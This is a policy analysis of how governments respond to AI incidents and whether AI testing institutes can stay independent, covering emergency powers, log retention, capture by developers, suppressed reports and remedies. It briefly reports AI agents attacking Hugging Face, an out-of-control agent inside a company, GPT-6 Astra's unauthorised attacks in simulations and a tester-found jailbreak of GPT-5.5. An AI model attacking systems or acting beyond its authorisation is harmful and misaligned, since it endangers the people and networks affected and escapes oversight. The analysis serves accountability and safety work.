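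An AI board would need technical staff, the right to see the logs and a way to protect trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that outsiders already inspect nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also guard their intellectual property. The comparison is fair on secrecy but weaker on investigative methods. Investigators can learn a lot from a broken part, but they don't yet have a reliable way to trace a model's behaviour to a cause in its training.

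The Biden administration set up the American Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major hacks. The board had no power to demand evidence, but in 2024 it published a severe report on a breach at Microsoft. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members. A board created by Congress, with members on fixed terms, would be harder to close.

### What is missing

During an attack, an official needs the power to make a developer stop a particular model or set of runs within the hour. The British and American testers have no such power, and the export law that the US government used against Anthropic in June was never meant for an out-of-control agent inside a company. A narrow emergency power, lasting perhaps 72 hours unless a judge extended it, would be enough for most incidents. It would not help with a model whose weights anyone can download, because the authorities would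 have to find and disconnect the machines running it.

**Access to logs.** OpenAI could reconstruct the June breach in August because it had kept the records. No general rule sets how long a developer must keep them, or in what form. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. These steps contain the danger, but investigators will eventually want to run the model again, so someone has to keep the key and a complete copy of the settings. Governments could require developers to keep agents' logs for at least a year and freeze them as soon as anyone reports an incident.

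**Exercises.** The Medicare email showed that a serious report could sit in a public inbox and then move slowly through the government. Officials could find such faults before a real incident by sending a mock report to one agency and timing how long it takes to reach the cyber coordinator and the AI institute. A harder exercise would start with an unidentified agent on a government network and no developer admitting responsibility. Britain, Australia and the United States have not announced regular exercises of this kind in their plans.

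A government needs someone with technical knowledge who can be reached at any time. The agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, and OpenAI's email reached Australia in the middle of the night. Tony Burke, the Australian home affairs minister, said the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use in an attack had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours.

Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Allowing for leave and training days at UK AISI's rate, it takes five people. An institute with a hundred technical staff can spare five, but one with a dozen would lose almost half its testers. Small institutes would do better to leave the night shift to the national cyber agency, which usually has one already, and keep one AI specialist on call at home for the agency to contact.

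## Can a government tester be independent?

Officials who respond to an AI incident may have to criticise a company whose next model they want to test, or the government that pays them. Testers face the same problem when there is no incident. They need models from developers and money from ministers, and those outside the United States often need American goodwill too, because most frontier developers are American. A tester is independent in practice if none of the parties it depends on can choose its tests, change its findings or withhold them from the people who need them.

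### Dependence on developers

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Companies can also influence an institute that makes no rules, which might then choose easy tests, soften its reports or publish them too late to matter. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies gain such influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies shape which problems officials work on, and nine mentioned companies' control of information.

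OpenAI supplied the malicious cyber requests that UK AISI used in its test of GPT-5.5. UK AISI found a jailbreak that worked on all of them, which embarrassed OpenAI, but a tester who uses only the developer's list won't find dangers the developer overlooked. UK AISI largely avoids this problem in its cyber capability tests by building its own simulated networks.

A developer could also punish an unwelcome report by withholding its next model. Some evidence suggests OpenAI hasn't done this. In September 2026 UK AISI reported GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations, and by 10 November OpenAI had given the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. This is only one case, and outsiders can't see any findings the testers toned down or left out. But a captured institute would probably not have published the September results.

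Many of the best testers learned their trade at the companies they now test. Paul Christiano, who leads AI safety work at the American centre, used to run model alignment at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Former employees may own shares in a developer or have friends there. Testers' hopes of a future job at a developer may be a bigger problem, because developers pay several times what a government can.

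American law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. For their first year, ethics rules also generally bar new officials from specific matters involving a former employer, unless their agency makes an exception. Former officials can never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they personally worked on, but they can usually join that company's staff at once. British civil servants must declare shares that could conflict with their work. For one or two years after leaving, depending on seniority, they may need permission to take a related job, and the government can impose a waiting period.

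These are general rules for officials, and neither institute seems to have published stricter ones for its testers. A tester who has seen several companies' unreleased models has much more information that a competitor would pay for than most officials do.

**Free use of models.** Developers usually run their own closed models for government testers and may also donate credits, which are prepaid use of a model. A government could easily pay instead. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $429, so a thousand runs at that price would cost $429,000, about 0.5 per cent of UK AISI's annual budget and 4 per cent of the American centre's. Paying would remove one favour, but the developer would still decide whether to offer an unreleased model.

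The full terms of the American testing agreements don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a company may read a report before publication, ask for deletions or block its release. Testers have to protect trade secrets, but they could publish the clauses on who controls the findings without revealing any.

OpenAI has lobbied to preserve the American centre's power and has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. The company may value good testing, or it may prefer a civilian tester that can't block releases over a security agency that could delay them. Industry support is weak evidence of capture, but a tester that relies on companies to defend its budget is less free to offend them.

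Developers also have influence over ministers. On 14 February 2025, the day Britain's institute took the name AI Security Institute, its parent department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. A minister who wants a company's investment has a reason to avoid a public quarrel with it over test results.

### The American centre loses two directors

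The American centre's troubles in 2026 came mainly from its own government. In April, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job within days of getting it. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

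Accounts of the removal differ. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in four days after Burns started, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in another direction, and *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process. Burns was very probably removed because of his link to Anthropic, since several news organisations reported this and nobody has publicly faulted his work, but the explanation rests on unnamed sources.

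A former Anthropic employee has a conflict of interest when he oversees tests of the company's models. The government could have kept Burns out of those tests, though this would have been awkward for a director because Anthropic is one of the main developers. Christiano stayed at the centre despite having worked at OpenAI, so the administration does not seem to have applied a general rule.

Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told reporters that Fall's appointment was always temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the department's April statement had simply called him the "next Director". NDTV reported that the administration gave no reason for his departure. Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks, but sixteen weeks later there was no permanent director, and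 the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, was filling in.

### The halt to public reports

In June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. White House officials had also told it to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Some later coverage dates the halt to August, which is when Congress began asking about it.

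The testing framework under the order was ready by early August, which largely removed that reason for the halt. But the Associated Press reported in November that the centre was still not publishing its research. It did help issue general advice on AI agents in October, so the halt seems to apply to results about particular models.

The centre kept testing and briefing officials but had little say in the decisions that followed. It appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the June export order. Transformer found that the order and its reversal owed more to a contest among presidential advisers, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles. The White House also did not name the centre among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

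### Reporting to the White House

The centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. Its sources were two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that officials will change or bury findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so. But an informal arrangement leaves few records of who asked for what, so improper pressure would be hard to detect.

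Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument is serious because the centre already had skilled staff but lacked influence. In Britain, Jade Leung has been a senior figure at UK AISI while also advising the prime minister, and the institute has kept publishing unflattering results about major developers. The main danger is therefore that testers lose control over what they may publish, as the American centre did months before the reports about its new reporting line.

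### The secret framework

The halt affected reports on individual models. The White House has also kept secret the voluntary framework that governs the testing. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four government bodies on 1 September. Its page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), argues that the government is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

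The two sides reached an agreement about the documents that month, but the government then declined to hand over key records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list:

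- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a cybersecurity law and the confidentiality of internal advice.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, includes discussion of the legal authority for the programme.
- The other 28 records, totalling 46 pages, are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners that officials had cleared for early access to a model. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists.

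The messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September. Officials were therefore clearing partners at least five weeks before the date on the framework. The earliest message came the day before OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, so it may well concern that model.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order but explains that publishing the benchmark could let adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect. Companies' customer lists are also trade secrets. Neither reason obviously applies to the deadlines developers must meet, the general criteria for choosing partners or what happens if officials and a company disagree.

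MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that on 3 August five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy, with a classified annex if necessary. This is a sensible way to divide the material. The senators also warned that companies and governments may switch to Chinese models if an unexplained American process can suddenly cut off access to American ones.

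Some test results are also dangerous to publish, but testers can usually report a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. The Government Accountability Office took this approach after its covert chatbot tests.

### The NSA's conflicting roles

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps set the classified cyber threshold and also decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists criticised this double role.

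Many regulators both write the rules and decide who passes. The FDA, for instance, writes rules for drug trials and decides which drugs to approve. Its rules are public, it publishes reasons for its approvals, and companies can challenge a refusal. But under the American AI framework, the public can't see the standard or the results, so it can't tell whether the NSA treats companies equally. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role.

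The NSA also uses these models. In April it was using Mythos Preview, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites, even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The agency's work includes breaking into foreign networks, so a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. It could be tempted to set a low threshold to get early access to more models, or to say little about a flaw it wants to exploit. No public evidence suggests that it has done either. Still, because the agency has these interests, someone outside it should also check its decisions.

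### Britain's lost access

Unlike the American centre, UK AISI also depends on foreign companies for access to their models. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the institute its new Mythos 5.1 model. Anthropic said the model was available only to certain American organisations.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. The White House and both companies gave Reuters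 no immediate comment, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

An American official told Politico that the reason was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Britain would probably want to do the same if the developers were based there. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release and had quick access to the first Mythos model in April, which is hard to reconcile with such a policy unless American testers had always finished first.

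Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, he said he was confident about access but that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

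UK AISI had access to an unreleased OpenAI model by November, when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Nothing public confirms that it has had similar access to Anthropic's newest models. The press reported that the American policy had been reversed, but neither government seems to have published the terms. It is therefore unclear whether American testers still go first, how long they can take and whether Britain gave anything in return. If American testers still go first and can take the full 30 days in the executive order, British banks and hospitals could be warned a month after American ones.

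### What other countries can do

UK AISI has some leverage with developers, because those that want secure models lose help finding weaknesses if they exclude it. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that the American centre found. The American centre may have reported weaknesses confidentially, so the cards are not a fair comparison of the two teams' skill.

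Few other countries have such a strong team. The European Union can legally demand access because developers want to sell there, but its powers mostly begin once a model is on the European market. A smaller country can buy access to released models like any customer and can test open-weight models as soon as they appear. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so a country testing them would learn of a danger several months after American officials could have.

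Countries that rely on other governments to test AI models early need good relations with more than one of those governments. They also need a few testers of their own, because an ally may withhold part of a result or describe it in a way that suits its own companies.

### Remedies

Seven remedies come up most often. The table shows which dependence each could reduce.

| Remedy | On developers | On its own government | On foreign governments |
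|---|---|---|---|
| Founding in statute | Only if the law includes a right of access | Yes, because closing the institute would take a new law | No |
| Fixed term for the director | No | A little, or more if dismissal is difficult | No |
| Guaranteed funding or industry fees | Fees could increase it | Yes | No |
| Duty to publish | Yes | Yes | Partly, but an ally can demand secrecy |
| Limits on moving to and from industry | Yes | No | No |
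| Outside review | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer reports to the legislature | A little |
| Separating testing from promotion | Yes | Partly | No |

A founding law would make an institute harder to close, but neither UK AISI nor the American centre has one. An American bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the centre in law and raise its funding to as much as $20 million. It would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. But a president can ignore an adviser established by law almost as easily as an informal one, so the law should also give the centre specific duties and a right to publish.

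**A fixed term** offers little protection if the government can still dismiss the director. James Comey was in the fourth year of a ten-year term as FBI director when Trump dismissed him. Stronger protection is legally uncertain in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president dismiss the head of the consumer finance agency only for specified reasons. A director who only tests and reports has much less power than the head of that agency, so the courts might accept some protection.

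The Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes Britain's official economic forecasts, is a better model. The chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss the office's head. A similar rule for UK AISI would stop ministers from quietly removing a director over an awkward report.

Guaranteed funding for several years would stop a minister from cutting the budget after a bad result. In 2026 about a third of the American centre's $15 million came from a temporary loan from a federal technology fund, which is a poor basis for hiring specialists. Congress could instead charge developers, as it has charged drug companies since 1992. A company now pays the FDA more than $4 million for a new drug application that includes clinical data, whether or not the agency approves the drug.

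The fees let the FDA hire more reviewers, and within a decade its typical approval time fell from more than two years to just over one. The fees now cover most of the cost of reviewing drugs. In return, the agency accepts deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years before Congress renews the fees. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but a testing institute should take the risk seriously, because a rushed reviewer may miss something.

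Fees would be riskier in AI because there are so few frontier developers. If five companies paid equal shares, losing one would cost the institute 20 per cent of its income. The fees would also have to be compulsory, or a company could stop paying after a bad report. The safest version would be a levy that the treasury collects and passes on under a multi-year budget, so the institute never has to negotiate with the companies about money.

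**A duty to publish** would probably do the most good, because it protects against pressure from both companies and ministers. An institute would have to publish the basic facts of every test, including any fixes, within a fixed time after release. It could leave out details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. Each exception should expire unless someone renews it, because a jailbreak that no longer works is much less dangerous to describe. A security-cleared official outside the institute should check the exceptions, or "national security" will soon become an excuse to withhold findings that are only embarrassing.

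**Limits on job moves** need care because strict ones would drive away the people a programme most needs. New staff could sell their shares in developers and not work on their former employer's models for a year. Those who leave could be paid to wait six months before joining a company whose unreleased model they tested. If 50 of UK AISI's technical staff left every year and half of them went to such companies, paying those 25 people for six months at an average salary of £100,000 would cost £1.25 million, about 2 per cent of the institute's budget. The rules should be public and apply to every company, so that a government can't use them as an excuse to remove someone like Burns.

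Outside review works best when the reviewer and the tester answer to different people. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term that the president can't cut short. In November 2026 it published unflattering results about four American companies' chatbots while the Commerce Department's testers said nothing publicly. But it tested products anyone could buy, so it didn't need developers' cooperation. To review tests of an unreleased model, outsiders would need the same access as the institute, so they would depend on developers too.

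**Separating testing from promotion** would help the American centre in particular. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, the centre's remit is to serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. Oduro (2025) objects in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable* that the renamed centre gave up its predecessor's aim of working with academics and civil society as well as companies.

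Congress has separated promotion from regulation before. In 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the job of regulation to a new agency. In 1996 it removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's duties, but two decades later the FAA still relied too heavily on Boeing. Changing an agency's duties helps only if its testers also have the staff and information to reach their own conclusions.

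The centre's place in government also matters. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. The Department of Energy has experience with nuclear secrets and powerful computers, but it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Moving the centre to the Department of War would bring it closer to the NSA and probably make it more secretive. An independent agency that reports to Congress would avoid most of these conflicts, but it would have less day-to-day influence on the White House.

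Britain can't remove its dependence on the United States by reforming its own institute. The two institutes already have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing models, but it did not prevent the September request. A firmer agreement would set a maximum delay for British testers and require written reasons for any refusal. A president could still break it, but the British government would know at once that it had lost access and could warn its banks and hospitals to take extra care.
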